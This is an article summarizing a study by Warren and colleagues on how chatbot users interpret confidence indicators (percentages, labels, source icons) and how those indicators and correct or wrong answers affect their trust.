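In initial hour-long interviews, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high". But they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it for the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. So some people would check an answer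 marked 85% and others wouldn't, even if the number were perfectly calibrated.

The team then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment.

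In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either correct or wrong. Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw source icons, with or without wording that suggested high or low confidence. The rest saw a confidence indicator, which was a label, a bubble or a percentage (either 85% or 30%).

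High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over all the forms of confidence. Participants rated correct answers higher than wrong ones by about the same amount, 0.15 points. Most of the people interviewed had preferred percentages, but participants trusted them least of all the indicators. Whatever the indicator, participants were more skeptical of answers about drug doses than of answers on other topics, although people had named health as the area where confidence mattered most.

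Participants then learned whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen some form of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the kind of indicator no longer made a difference. Trust fell a little further when the chatbot had expressed high confidence. This fits one interviewee's reaction to the idea of a confident mistake, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable for this reason. But a number that is deliberately too low is also miscalibrated, and it would lead users to check answers they could have accepted.

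The experiment doesn't show whether calibrated confidence would help people make better decisions. The researchers attached high and low confidence to correct and wrong answers alike, so the confidence indicator contained no information about which answers were right. The participants also had no decision to make, and each saw only one answer, not enough to learn whether a chatbot that reports 85% confidence is right 85% of the time.
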